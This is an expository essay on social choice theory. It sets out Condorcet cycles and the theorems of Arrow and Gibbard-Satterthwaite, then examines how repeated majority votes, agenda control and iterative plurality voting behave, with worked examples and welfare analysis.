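# Voting in repeated rounds as a way to combine human preferences

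## Why one-shot votes run into impossibility theorems, and what rounds can change

Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' preferences into one decision. Most of its classic results concern the one-shot vote, in which each voter submits one ballot and the result follows at once. Many real bodies vote more than once. A committee may vote, look at the count, argue and vote again. In what theorists call iterative voting, voters see the current result and can change their ballots before the outcome is final. Other procedures remove one candidate after each ballot, or put the same question to the same people year after year.

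Whether extra rounds can repair the defects of a single vote depends on what those defects are. Two theorems, one by Kenneth Arrow and one by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, describe them precisely.

### Three voters and a cycle

The oldest of these defects needs only three voters and three options. Call the options a, b and c. The list of all voters' rankings is a preference profile, and this is the troublesome one:

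| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Now let the three vote on the options two at a time. Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a, so each pairwise vote is decided by two votes to one. This pattern is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The majority preferences don't form a coherent ranking, even though each voter's preferences do. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, and this profile has none.

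The committee could still reach a decision by voting in stages. Suppose the chair puts a against b and then the winner against c. Then a beats b, c beats a, and the committee adopts c. If the chair starts with b against c, the committee adopts a, and if the chair starts with c against a, it adopts b. Whichever option enters last wins, so the chair in effect makes the decision by choosing the order.

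Cycles also turn up in real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated each measurement's ranking of language models as a vote. On a test of formal logic, the ranking by accuracy was GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5; by speed it was Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4; and by answer length it was GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5. These rankings form Condorcet's profile. Searching over sets of three measurements, they found cycles on tests in 51 of 57 subjects. Human electorates, however, often do have a Condorcet winner. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, give the example of a Scottish ward in 2022 where voters preferred Cathy McEwan to each of the other four candidates.

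### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's example shows a problem with one procedure, pairwise majority voting. Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable procedure should meet and looked for procedures that met them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions in their now standard form.

1. Unrestricted domain: the procedure must work for every possible profile. With three voters, three options and ties allowed, each voter has 13 possible rankings, so the procedure must handle 13³ = 2,197 profiles, Condorcet's among them.
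2. Social ordering: the result must always be a ranking of the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties and never with a cycle. Pairwise majority voting fails this condition on the profile above.
3. Weak Pareto, or unanimity: if every voter strictly prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must agree. A constitution that placed a above b for good would fail as soon as all the voters came to prefer b.
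4. Non-dictatorship: there must be no voter whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want. A procedure that simply copies out voter 1's ranking fails.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two against each other.

An example with the Borda count shows what the fifth condition rules out. The count here gives an option two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. On Condorcet's profile every option gets three points, so a and c tie. Now suppose the voters change only where they rank b, so that voter 1 ranks b over a over c, voter 2 ranks c over a over b, and voter 3 ranks b over c over a. Every voter still orders a and c as before. But a now has two points and c has three, so the group ranks c above a only because opinions about b changed.

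Arrow proved that with at least two voters and three or more options, no procedure meets all five conditions. List (2017) points out in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* that majority voting meets all five when there are only two options.

Pairwise majority voting, the method in Condorcet's example, meets every condition of Arrow's theorem except social ordering. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that any procedure that meets the other four conditions will, on some profile, produce a cycle through all the options. This is worse than a cycle among only three options, which might leave a fourth ranked above the rest.

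Asking for slightly less than a full ranking is not much of an escape from Arrow's theorem. Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's other conditions become compatible if the group's strict preferences have to be transitive but its ties do not. Gibbard then showed that every such procedure has a set of people, the oligarchs, who get their way whenever they all agree. Each oligarch can also block a strict group preference that goes against their own. A dictatorship is the case with one oligarch.

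Most familiar voting rules give up independence instead. Arrow's theorem establishes only that a violation occurs for some possible set of ballots, and the severity varies a good deal. Sana and colleagues measured it in 1,070 Scottish local elections by removing candidates one at a time and counting how much the order of the remaining ones changed. The Borda count was the most stable of the five rules they compared, ahead of plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. So a rule can violate independence in principle and still work tolerably well on the ballots people actually cast.

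### From a ranking to a single winner

A group hiring one person doesn't need a complete ranking of the applicants. Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, uses this observation to introduce the second theorem, suggesting that Arrow may have asked for too much and that a procedure that only picks a winner could do better. Such a procedure, however, faces the problem of strategic voting.

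Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* gives a small example of a voter who gains by misreporting a preference. Three voters use plurality voting, with ties going to the candidate whose letter comes first in the alphabet. Voter 1 votes for a and voter 2 for b. Voter 3 prefers c to b and b to a. If voter 3 votes honestly for c, all three candidates tie and a, voter 3's last choice, wins. If voter 3 votes for b instead, b wins.

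A procedure is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that this requirement is very restrictive. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) restates the result. If a procedure picks a single option from ranked ballots without using chance, then voters can manipulate it, or it guarantees one fixed person their first choice among the possible outcomes, or it has at most two possible outcomes.

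Like Arrow's theorem, this theorem shows only what can happen on some profile. It does not show that most voters in most elections could gain from a false ballot, and a voter who could gain may lack the information to notice. But a later result by Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz, reported by Conitzer and Walsh, limits how rare manipulable profiles can be. If a rule with three or more options is some distance from every strategy-proof rule, the chance that a randomly drawn profile is open to manipulation falls no faster than an inverse polynomial in the numbers of voters and options. This may not carry over to real profiles, which usually have more structure than random ones.

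Strategic voting can hide how popular a candidate is, which is Conitzer and Walsh's strongest answer to people who see nothing wrong with it. If nearly everybody likes a candidate but nearly everybody expects that candidate to lose, voters will choose someone else to avoid wasting their ballots. The candidate then loses, and the count doesn't show how many people liked them. Strategic voting also gives well-informed voters an advantage over the rest. On this view, much of the damage comes from what voters don't know about one another, and an earlier round could supply some of that information.

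### Why more rounds do not escape by themselves

Using several rounds does not by itself put a procedure outside both theorems, because Gibbard's original paper covers more than single ballots. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) derived the voting result from a more general theorem about game forms. A game form is any scheme in which the outcome depends on what the participants do, and its description does not include their preferences. Their actions need not be rankings, or ballots of any kind.

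The theorem applies to voting in rounds because of how it defines a strategy. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, notes that the definition includes "contingency plans", which are complete instructions for what a participant will do in every situation that might arise. In an election among three candidates with a runoff between the top two, a plan names a candidate for the first round and a choice for each of the three pairs that could reach the runoff. That makes 3 × 2³ = 24 plans, and there are more if the second choice can also depend on the exact first-round count. Once every voter has fixed a plan, the whole election is determined, so the two rounds can be treated as a single round in which each voter chooses a plan.

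A strategy is dominant if it serves a voter at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other voters do. Gibbard proved that if a game form has three or more possible outcomes and gives every voter a dominant strategy for every preference they might hold, then it has a dictator. A dictator here is a participant who can force any of the possible outcomes by choosing the right strategy.

Suppose nine people vote in a two-round runoff. Four rank a over b over c, three rank c over b over a, and two rank b over a over c. If all vote honestly, a gets four votes, c three and b two, and a beats c in the runoff by six to three. If one supporter of c votes for b in the first round, the runoff is between a and b, and b wins by five to four. That voter gets their second choice rather than their last. But voting for b would be a mistake if b's two supporters ranked c second, because an honest first-round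 vote would then put c in the runoff, where c would beat a by five to four. The best first ballot depends on how other people will vote later, so neither voting for c nor voting for b is a dominant strategy.

No arrangement of rounds can avoid this. Suppose some multi-round procedure gave every voter a dominant plan for every preference. Then a clerk could ask each voter for a ranking, look up the dominant plan for that ranking, and play out all the rounds on the voters' behalf. Nobody would have a reason to lie to the clerk, so this would be a strategy-proof one-shot vote. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out such a vote when there are three or more possible outcomes and no dictator.

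Gibbard's own proof uses this construction and then applies Arrow's theorem. To compare two options x and y, Gibbard moves both to the top of every voter's ranking, keeps each voter's order between them, and arranges the other options below in one fixed order. Whichever of the two the clerk's procedure then elects wins the comparison. The result can depend only on how voters rank x against y, so independence holds. Gibbard showed that these comparisons form a ranking and satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions except non-dictatorship. By Arrow's theorem there must be a dictator, and that person is also a dictator of the original game form.

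Arrow's theorem also applies to rounds. If a fixed procedure, however long, ends by assigning one full ranking to each starting profile, it is one of the procedures Arrow considered and must break one of the five conditions. Repeating a vote with new candidates and new voters does not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if no good method exists for even one fixed set of people and options, there is presumably none that a society could use repeatedly.

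Gibbard's theorem applies only to procedures that produce an outcome for every combination of voters' plans. It therefore covers an open-ended process only if the rules specify what happens when voters never stop changing their ballots. The theorem also excludes procedures that involve chance.

### The assumptions that a repeated scheme can drop

A scheme with several rounds has to give something up, and five assumptions are the usual candidates.

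The first requirement we can drop is that voters have dominant strategies. In the earlier example with three plurality voters and an alphabetical tie-break, the voters can now revise their ballots after each count. They start by voting honestly, so each option gets one vote and option a wins the tie-break. A voter's best response is the ballot that gives them the best result if the other ballots stay the same. Voter 3's best response is to vote for b, which then wins with two votes. No single voter can now get a better result by changing their ballot, so this set of ballots is an equilibrium. The term also applies to sets of whole strategies. A repeated process converges when it reaches a state that no longer changes. A process that keeps moving can also converge by settling into a stable long-run distribution, where each state comes up in a steady share of the rounds.

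Equilibrium is a much weaker requirement than strategy-proofness. If all three voters had started by voting for a, that would also have been an equilibrium, even though voters 2 and 3 both prefer b, because a would still have two votes if any one voter switched. Conitzer and Walsh stress that most voting games have a vast number of equilibria, many of them senseless. Proving that voting converges therefore doesn't show that it reaches a good equilibrium, which needs separate study.

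Stricter notions of equilibrium exclude some of the bad cases. In a strong equilibrium, no group of voters can change their ballots together so that all of them gain. This rules out the unanimous vote for a, because two supporters of b could switch together and both gain. In *Power Structure and Cardinality Restrictions for Paretian Social Choice Rules*, Packel cites findings that procedures without a dictator, and even ones that treat all voters alike, become possible when strong equilibrium replaces dominant strategies. Packel also cites joint work with Donald Saari in which weaker equilibrium conditions still tended to leave procedures either highly indecisive or undemocratic.

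The order of voting also matters. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) distinguishes iterative voting from sequential voting, in which people vote one after another and see the earlier votes, as in a Doodle poll. If all preferences are strict and everybody knows them, sequential voting has a single equilibrium winner when voters reason backwards from the last ballot. This avoids the problem of too many equilibria, but Conitzer and Walsh describe voting rules and preference profiles for which the equilibrium result is plainly bad, though results look less bad in simulations on random profiles.

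Arrow's framework also takes each profile of preferences as given, but people who talk between votes may come to rank the options differently. List therefore treats discussion as a possible way around Arrow's theorem. Majority cycles would not arise if discussion left the group with single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when all voters share one left-to-right order of the options and each voter likes options less the further they lie from that voter's favourite. Morreau (2025) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that Condorcet's profile fits no such order.

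The assumption of determinism can also be dropped, but Gibbard's 1977 paper shows that strategy-proofness still restricts which schemes are possible. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is strategy-proof, and so is drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them. Every strategy-proof scheme that uses chance is a random mixture of schemes in which either one voter has all the influence or only two options can win. If the scheme must also never elect an option that everybody ranks below some other one, it must choose a dictator at random.

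A random ballot can miss an obvious compromise. Suppose two voters each value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a third option at 0.9. A random ballot gives each voter an expected value of 0.5, while choosing the third option would give both 0.9. Better lotteries exist if we also give up strategy-proofness. One is the maximal lottery, a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin.

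Arrow and Gibbard also consider one decision at a time. Arrow allowed only rankings as input because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. When a group faces many decisions, a scheme can link them so that voters must give up influence on one to gain it on another, and their choices then reveal something about how strong their preferences are. Linking does not generally restore dominant strategies, because the whole series is still a game form whose outcomes are combinations of decisions. Gibbard's theorem therefore applies again if voters may hold any preferences over those combinations.

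The last assumption is that the result depends only on preferences. Arrow came to defend the demand for a ranking because a transitive group preference makes the choice independent of the path taken to reach it. The economist Charles Plott later showed that a slightly weaker condition is enough. A repeated scheme can let the result depend on the path, so that the same voters with the same rankings reach different results depending on the order of the votes or the policy in force when they began. The chair of the three-member committee could decide among a, b and c by choosing that order. Fixing the order in advance would remove this power, but it would also make the result a function of the voters' plans again, so Gibbard's theorem would apply.

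## Repeated majority votes against the current policy

The simplest way to repeat a majority vote is to have someone propose an alternative to the current policy in each round. Everybody votes between the two, and the winner becomes the current policy for the next round. Legislatures amend bills in much the same way. In *A Foundation for Strategic Agenda Voting*, Apesteguia, Ballester and Masatlioglu (2012) call the version with a fixed list of options the amendment procedure, and list the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland among its users.

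Each vote in the series is between only two options, and majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions when there are only two. Any problem must therefore come from how the votes are combined.

### Dividing 100 units

Three voters have to divide 100 units of money, and each cares only about their own share. They start from an almost equal division and vote four times. Shares are listed in the order voter 1, voter 2, voter 3.

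| Vote | Current division | Proposal | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33, 33, 34 | 50, 50, 0 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 50, 50, 0 | 99, 0, 1 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 99, 0, 1 | 0, 30, 70 | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 30, 70 | 33, 33, 34 | 1 and 2 | 3 |

Two votes are enough to give voter 1 almost everything. Voter 2 supports the first proposal and voter 3 the second, but both end up far worse off than at the start. Two more votes bring back the original division, and the series could begin again. A majority can defeat any division, because some two voters can always take the third voter's share and split it. The result therefore depends on when the voting stops. Voter 1 would like to stop after the second vote and voter 3 after the third.

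If proposals may leave money unspent, a series of majority votes can leave every voter worse off, even though no single vote goes against a unanimous preference. Suppose the third proposal gives the voters 0, 1 and 2 units and leaves 97 unspent. Voters 2 and 3 each gain a unit compared with the current division of 99, 0 and 1, so the proposal passes, and all three voters now have less than they had at the start.

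### McKelvey's theorem

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), Richard McKelvey proved that chains like this are normal whenever a decision has more than one dimension. He modelled each policy as a point in a space whose axes might be the tax rate and the defence budget. Every voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy is closer to it.

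The theorem requires that every policy loses to some other policy in a majority vote. A finite chain of proposals, each of which beats the one before, then links any two policies. An agenda setter (the person who decides what comes to a vote, and in what order) can use such a chain to lead the group from any starting policy to any other. To do this, the agenda setter has to know everybody's preferences, and the voters have to vote sincerely, choosing the policy they prefer in each round without thinking about later rounds.

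The requirement that every policy can lose is easy to meet. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain why for an odd number of voters in two dimensions. A median line is a line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. A policy is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. If three voters' ideal points form a triangle, each side is a median line, and the three sides have no point in common, so every policy can lose.

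The agenda setter can also use median lines to find a winning proposal. They pick a median line that doesn't pass through the current policy and propose a point just short of the current policy's mirror image on the other side. The voters whose ideal points lie on the line or beyond it are a majority, and they are all closer to the new point. If the median lines don't all meet in one point, the agenda setter can always choose one that puts the new policy further from the centre of the electorate than the old one. After a few such votes, the policy is so far from the centre that almost any target looks attractive by comparison, and the last vote moves it straight to the one the agenda setter wants.

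*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result well beyond voters who rank policies by distance from their ideal policy. The result holds whenever voters' preferences are continuous and no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Virtually every policy then belongs to a single majority cycle, including policies that everybody likes less than some alternative.

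### How far an agenda setter can get in practice

McKelvey's theorem gives no limit on how many votes the chain may need. Feld and colleagues give one using the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every median line. A single vote can move the policy away from the yolk's centre by at most twice its radius. If the yolk is small, as they expect it usually is, reaching an extreme outcome takes a long series of proposals that swing back and forth across the whole space. Moving towards the centre never takes more than two votes.

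Ordinary rules of procedure tighten these limits. If no proposal may lie more than six yolk radii from the current policy, the agenda setter's largest outward step falls to less than a third of what it would otherwise be at ten radii from the centre, and to a tenth at thirty radii. Parliaments in the British and American tradition normally bring the original policy into the voting last, so the final outcome must beat it directly. In the division of 100 units, that rule would limit voter 1 to 66 units instead of 99, because one of the other two voters would have to end up with more than they started with.

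Repeated votes work well in the rare case where an unbeaten policy exists. If the number of voters is odd and each prefers policies closer to their own ideal, the policy closer to the unbeaten one wins every vote, so each change moves policy towards it. With an even number of voters, the unbeaten policy may not defeat every alternative directly. In *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026) prove that a finite series of sincere majority votes still leads to the unbeaten policy from any starting point. Their result requires at least four voters, and the policy must be the only unbeaten one and lie in the interior of the policy space.

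### Voters who look ahead

Sincere voting left voter 2 worse off in the division of 100 units. If voter 2 had known that the proposal 99, 0, 1 was coming next, voter 2 would have rejected 50, 50, 0. The original division would then have won both votes.

Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that foresight of this kind does restrain an agenda setter who must announce all the proposals in advance. The setter cannot obtain a policy that the starting policy "covers". Policy A covers policy B if A beats B and every policy that beats A also beats B.

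But many committee chairs choose the next proposal only after seeing the last result. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that this freedom can give the agenda setter complete control, even over voters who reason perfectly. Its example has four policies, three voters and an agenda setter who has no vote.

| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
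|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The starting policy is z, there are three rounds, and all three voters prefer z to w. The setter gets w anyway by proposing y, then x, then w.

This follows from reasoning backwards from the last round. If the current policy in that round is x, the setter proposes w and it passes. If it is y, the setter can get x, and if it is z, the setter can get y. By the same reasoning, with two rounds left, y leads to w and z leads to x. The first vote, between y and z, therefore decides whether the final policy is w or x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote for y. This is the right vote for voter 1, even though y is their last choice and z is their first. The voters would all gain if they could commit to rejecting every proposal, but at each step a majority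 does better by accepting. A setter who had to announce the proposals in advance could get no further than x.

Ali and colleagues prove that an agenda setter with enough rounds always gets their favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. With a finite list of policies and strict preferences, one round fewer than the number of policies is enough. In the standard spatial model, this condition almost always holds when there are three or more dimensions, so a setter who is blocked on a simple question can gain by bundling it with others.

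Dividing money also meets the condition, and three rounds are enough. Suppose a setter without a vote may keep whatever the three voters don't receive, and the starting division is again 33, 33, 34. In whole units, the setter can offer the voters 34, 34, 0, then 35, 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2, and keep 97 units. Voters 2 and 3 pass all three proposals even though they foresee the outcome, because rejecting any proposal would lead to 35, 0, 1, which leaves each of them one unit worse off.

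### Taking proposals from random participants

The scheme does not need a single agenda setter. In *Iterated Majority Voting*, Airiau and Endriss study a version in which a participant chosen at random each round makes a proposal. That person may propose any option, including one that has already lost, or may leave things as they are. A proposal passes if its share of the votes exceeds a fixed quota, which is half under majority rule. People who are indifferent abstain.

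This takes away the chair's power to choose the order, but the cycles remain. In Airiau and Endriss's example, seven people share six goods, r1 to r6, and everyone prefers having more goods to fewer.

| Person | Allocation A | Allocation A′ | Allocation A″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | r1 | r1, r4 |
| 2 | none | r2 | r2, r5 |
| 3 | none | r3 | r3, r6 |
| 4 | r1 | none | none |
| 5 | r2, r3 | none | none |
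| 6 | r4 | r4 | none |
| 7 | r5, r6 | r5, r6 | none |

The group first replaces A with A′ by three votes to two, with persons 6 and 7 abstaining because the change doesn't affect them. It then replaces A′ with A″, again by three to two, with persons 4 and 5 abstaining. Finally, persons 4 to 7 outvote the other three and restore A, so without a further rule the voting could continue forever.

One way to avoid cycles is to allow only preferences that cannot produce them. Single-peaked preferences meet this requirement, as does a broader class that Amartya Sen described. But this restriction violates Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain, and the designer of a voting procedure can rarely influence what the voters want.

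Another way to end the cycle is to forbid proposals that the group has already considered. Starting from A, the group would then move to A′ and A″ and stop there, although a majority would rather go back to A. Starting from A′, it would stop at A, so the result depends on the starting point. The rule also requires a record of every option the group has considered, which Airiau and Endriss note may take a lot of memory. With six goods and seven people, there are 7⁶ = 117,649 possible allocations.

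A different voting rule may not remove the cycles either, and rules that do remove them have other drawbacks. A two-thirds quota would block all three moves in the example, but it would also keep whichever allocation came first in place. At the extreme, a rule that passes only unopposed changes leads, given enough rounds, to an outcome that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else. However, anyone who is happy with the starting policy can block a change, so the outcome depends heavily on that policy. With a quota of zero, the starting policy has no influence, because whoever makes the last proposal gets their favourite.

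*The Evolution of Collective Choice Under Majority Rule* (Okada and Sawa, 2020) makes a better case for high quotas. In its model, challengers are chosen at random and voters occasionally vote for the wrong option. These mistakes can dislodge a policy that the quota would otherwise protect. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only policy that persists in the long run as mistakes become rare, under any quota from a simple majority to unanimity. If none exists and the policy space has several dimensions, a high enough quota favours the policies whose largest opposing group is as small as possible. But the rarer the mistakes, the longer a group may be stuck with a bad starting policy.

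### Setting a last round

Airiau and Endriss's remedy is to limit the number of rounds. They assume that all voters know each other's preferences and plan backwards from the final round. In an example with three voters and a majority cycle among three options, the voters' expected payoffs settle at about 2.08, 2.65 and 2.76 as the number of rounds grows, whichever option they start from. The outcome of any one series of votes still depends on chance.

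Such convergence is common but not certain. In simulations with 15 options and 100 voters with random preferences, the starting policy's influence always died away when the quota was below half. At exactly half, it died away about 80% of the time, and at 60% or more it never did. Ties were the main obstacle under majority rule. When an odd number of voters and fine-grained preferences ruled out ties, every simulated case converged.

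The deadline can also lead the group to vote out a Condorcet winner. Airiau and Endriss describe four options that give three voters payoffs of (4, 4, 4), (6, 2, 3), (2, 6, 2) and (3, 0, 6). The first option beats each of the others, so it stays if it is in place in the last round. But with two rounds left, voters 1 and 3 would both vote to replace it with (3, 0, 6), because the random proposal that follows would give each of them an expected payoff of 4⅓.

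Control of the deadline matters as much as control of the proposals. Ali and colleagues point to earlier models in which voting can continue indefinitely and the prospect of endless reconsideration severely limits a single agenda setter. A known last round removes that limit, so an agenda setter has good reason to invent one. Majority voting in repeated rounds therefore leaves Condorcet's cycle in place and lets the person who orders or stops the votes choose the outcome. Choosing the proposer by lot spreads this power among more people but may not weaken it. Okada and Sawa cite a result by Kalandrakis on three people who divide a dollar again in every period. A randomly chosen person proposes each division, and the previous division stays in force if the proposal fails. Kalandrakis found that the proposer in each period eventually takes the whole dollar.

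## Plurality votes that can be changed after each count

Iterative voting keeps every option on the ballot while people revise their votes, whereas an agenda setter gains power by putting only two options to the vote at a time. Committees use iterative voting when they hold straw polls before a final vote, and so do users of the scheduling site Doodle when they log in again to change their answers. The method assumes that people will vote strategically and relies on later rounds to deal with the consequences, so it isn't designed to be strategy-proof.

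Reshef Meir and three co-authors proposed the standard model in 2010. Everyone starts by voting honestly under plurality rule, and ties go to the option that comes first alphabetically. Voters may then change their ballots one at a time, in any order. Each makes a best response, meaning the ballot that would give them the best result if voting closed right then. Voters who can't improve the result keep their ballots, and the process ends at an equilibrium, when no voter can improve the result by changing only their own ballot.

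### Nine voters and a three-way tie

Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, illustrate the model with nine voters.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a | c | b |
| 4, 5 | b | c | a |
| 6 | b | a | c |
| 7, 8, 9 | c | b | a |

Each option gets three honest votes, so a wins the tie. Voters 1 to 3 are happy with that. Voter 6 could change the winner only to c, which voter 6 likes even less than a. The other five voters all rank a last, and any one of them can make another option win by changing their vote.

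Suppose voter 7 moves first and switches from c to b. Then b leads with four votes to three for a and two for c. No voter can get a result they prefer by changing their vote, so b wins. The same happens if voter 8 or 9 moves first.

If voter 4 moves first, the result is different. Voter 4 switches from b to c, which now leads with four votes. Voter 6 dislikes c most and switches from b to a, which ties with c at four votes each and wins the tie-break. Voter 5 then switches from b to c, and c wins by five votes to four. If voter 5 moves first, the sequence is the same with voters 4 and 5 swapped.

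To compare the outcomes, suppose a voter gets u₁ units of welfare if their first choice wins, u₂ for their second and u₃ for their third.

| Winner | Total welfare | Total if the values are 2, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a (honest ballots) | 3u₁ + u₂ + 5u₃ | 7 |
| b | 3u₁ + 3u₂ + 3u₃ | 9 |
| c | 3u₁ + 5u₂ + u₃ | 11 |

Both possible final winners are better than a as long as people value their second choice above their third. The winner of the honest count, a, was the worst option, since it loses head-to-head votes against both b and c. The Condorcet winner is c.

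But if the voters who prefer c move first, b wins, and if the voters who prefer b move first, c wins, so each side would do better to wait for the other. The model rules out waiting because its voters look only at the current count. Meir defends this assumption by arguing that voters usually don't know each other's preferences or who will move next, so they have little basis for planning ahead.

### Why the voting stops

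The proof of convergence tracks the potential winners, which are the current winner and any option that one more vote would elect. At the start, every ballot names either the voter's favourite among the potential winners or an option outside that group. *Iterative Voting* (Meir, 2017) shows that this remains true after every change.

Voters for the current winner therefore never switch, because they already have the best result they can get. This means the winning score never falls. An option gains votes only by becoming the winner, so an option that leaves the list of potential winners can never return. As the list shrinks, each voter who changes their ballot has to choose an option they like less than the one they are leaving. With m options, a voter can do this at most m − 1 times, so n voters can make at most n(m − 1) changes in total. For nine voters and three options the limit is 18,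 although there were never more than three changes in the example.

In that example, all three options were potential winners at the start. Voter 7's switch to b eliminated c, while voter 4's switch to c eliminated b. Mousseau, Surugue and colleagues point out in *On Iterative Voting Outcomes in Plurality Elections* that once only two potential winners remain, the one that wins head to head also wins the vote, so the order in which people move matters only while there are three or more.

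If there are more voters than options, the shrinking list also prevents the group from choosing an option that everybody ranks below some other one. Some option starts with at least two votes, so every potential winner has at least one voter who ranks it first.

Convergence depends on the details of the model, however. One requirement is that voters switch directly to the option they want to elect. Meir gives an example with three voters in which indirect moves continue forever. One voter always votes for a. Voter 1 prefers a to b to c but starts by voting for b, and voter 2 prefers c to b to a and starts by voting for c. Each option has one vote, and a wins the tie. Voter 2 switches to b and elects it. Voter 1 then switches from b to c, which restores the tie and elects a. Voter 2 switches to c and elects it, and voter 1 switches back to b, which returns the votes to where they started.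 If voter 1 had switched from b to a instead, the voting would have ended.

Voters must also move one at a time. Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Trembling toward Duverger*, describe four voters, two of whom always vote for candidate a. The third ranks b over c over a, the fourth ranks c over b over a, and both start by voting for their favorite. If a lottery breaks ties, the third voter can give c an even chance of winning by switching to it, and the fourth can do the same for b. When both switch at once, the count is still two, one and one, and in the next round they switch back.

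Meir and his co-authors also found cycles when some votes carry more weight than others. Voters then no longer share one list of potential winners, because a voter with three votes may be able to make an option win when a voter with one vote cannot.

Most other voting rules can also cycle. Among rules that award points for each place in a ranking, only plurality and veto are sure to converge. Under veto, everyone votes against one option, and the option with the fewest votes against it wins. The Borda count lets a voter lower the winner's score by ranking it last, so options that had fallen behind can come back. Still, Meir reports that simulated votes almost always reach an equilibrium, and quickly, even under rules that don't guarantee convergence.

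### What strategic voting does to welfare

In 2013 Simina Brânzei and three co-authors studied how much worse the winner can become through a series of best responses. Their measure, the dynamic price of anarchy, compares the winner under honest voting with the worst winner that best responses can reach, assuming the least favourable preferences and order of moves. They scored both winners by the points the voting rule gives them on the honest ballots.

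Plurality does very well by this standard. The final winner can have at most one fewer first-choice supporter than the honest winner, because it must have been a potential winner from the start. The ratio between the two winners' scores can grow in proportion to the number of options under veto with four or more options, and in proportion to the number of voters under the Borda count.

Plurality's good result owes a lot to the measure, which ignores everything below a voter's first choice. Kavner and Xia gave second and third choices a value as well, and found that the worst-case loss then grows linearly with the electorate. Their proof includes a recipe for bad cases, which for 98 voters and three options gives this one:

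| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | a | c | b |
| 33 | b | a | c |
| 15 | c | a | b |
| 17 | c | b | a |

Options a and b tie with 33 votes each, c has 32, and a wins the tie. The supporters of c then take turns switching to whichever of the other two they prefer. Fifteen move to a and sixteen to b, so b wins by 49 to 48. If a voter's first, second and third choices are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, welfare falls from 114 to 83. The same construction with 998 voters produces a loss of 331 points.

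The final result agrees with the majority, which prefers b to a by 50 to 48. But all 48 voters who prefer a to b rank b last, while most of b's supporters rank a second. The majority preferences also form a cycle, because a beats c by 66 to 32 and c beats b by 65 to 33. Revising the ballots settled only the choice between a and b, without taking the other two majorities into account.

Kavner and Xia then studied the average case, in which every voter is equally likely to hold each possible ranking. They found that strategic voting increases total welfare by at least a constant amount, even under the worst possible order of moves. The probability that exactly two options are close enough for one vote to matter falls in proportion to 1/√n as the number of voters n grows. In such a near-tie, the process picks the option that wins head to head, which raises total welfare by an average amount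 proportional to √n. The √n factors cancel, so the expected gain from these near-ties stays roughly constant as n grows. Near-ties among three or more options can reduce welfare, but they are so rare that their effect on the average disappears in large electorates. Simulations with four options and 100 to 1,000 voters, using ten million random profiles for each size, agreed with the theorem.

This benefit is small because the constant is a total for the whole electorate, so each voter's share shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

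The result also depends on the assumption that rankings are uniformly random, which researchers widely regard as implausible. In a follow-up, *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, Kavner and Xia (2024) kept two options, a and b, equally popular but made the rankings lopsided. Voters who favour a always rank b second, voters who favour b always rank a last, and the supporters of c split evenly between the other two. Each voter favours a with probability p and b with the same probability, where p is between a third and a half. In large electorates with an even number of voters, strategic voting raises average welfare if p is below 0.4 and lowers it if p is above 0.4. With an odd number of voters, strategic voting always raises average welfare.

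A single extra voter can turn an average loss into an average gain. In this electorate, replacing a with b is very good for b's supporters and only mildly bad for a's, and replacing b with a does the reverse. The large gains and losses almost cancel, and the small difference that remains depends on details such as whether the number of voters is odd or even.

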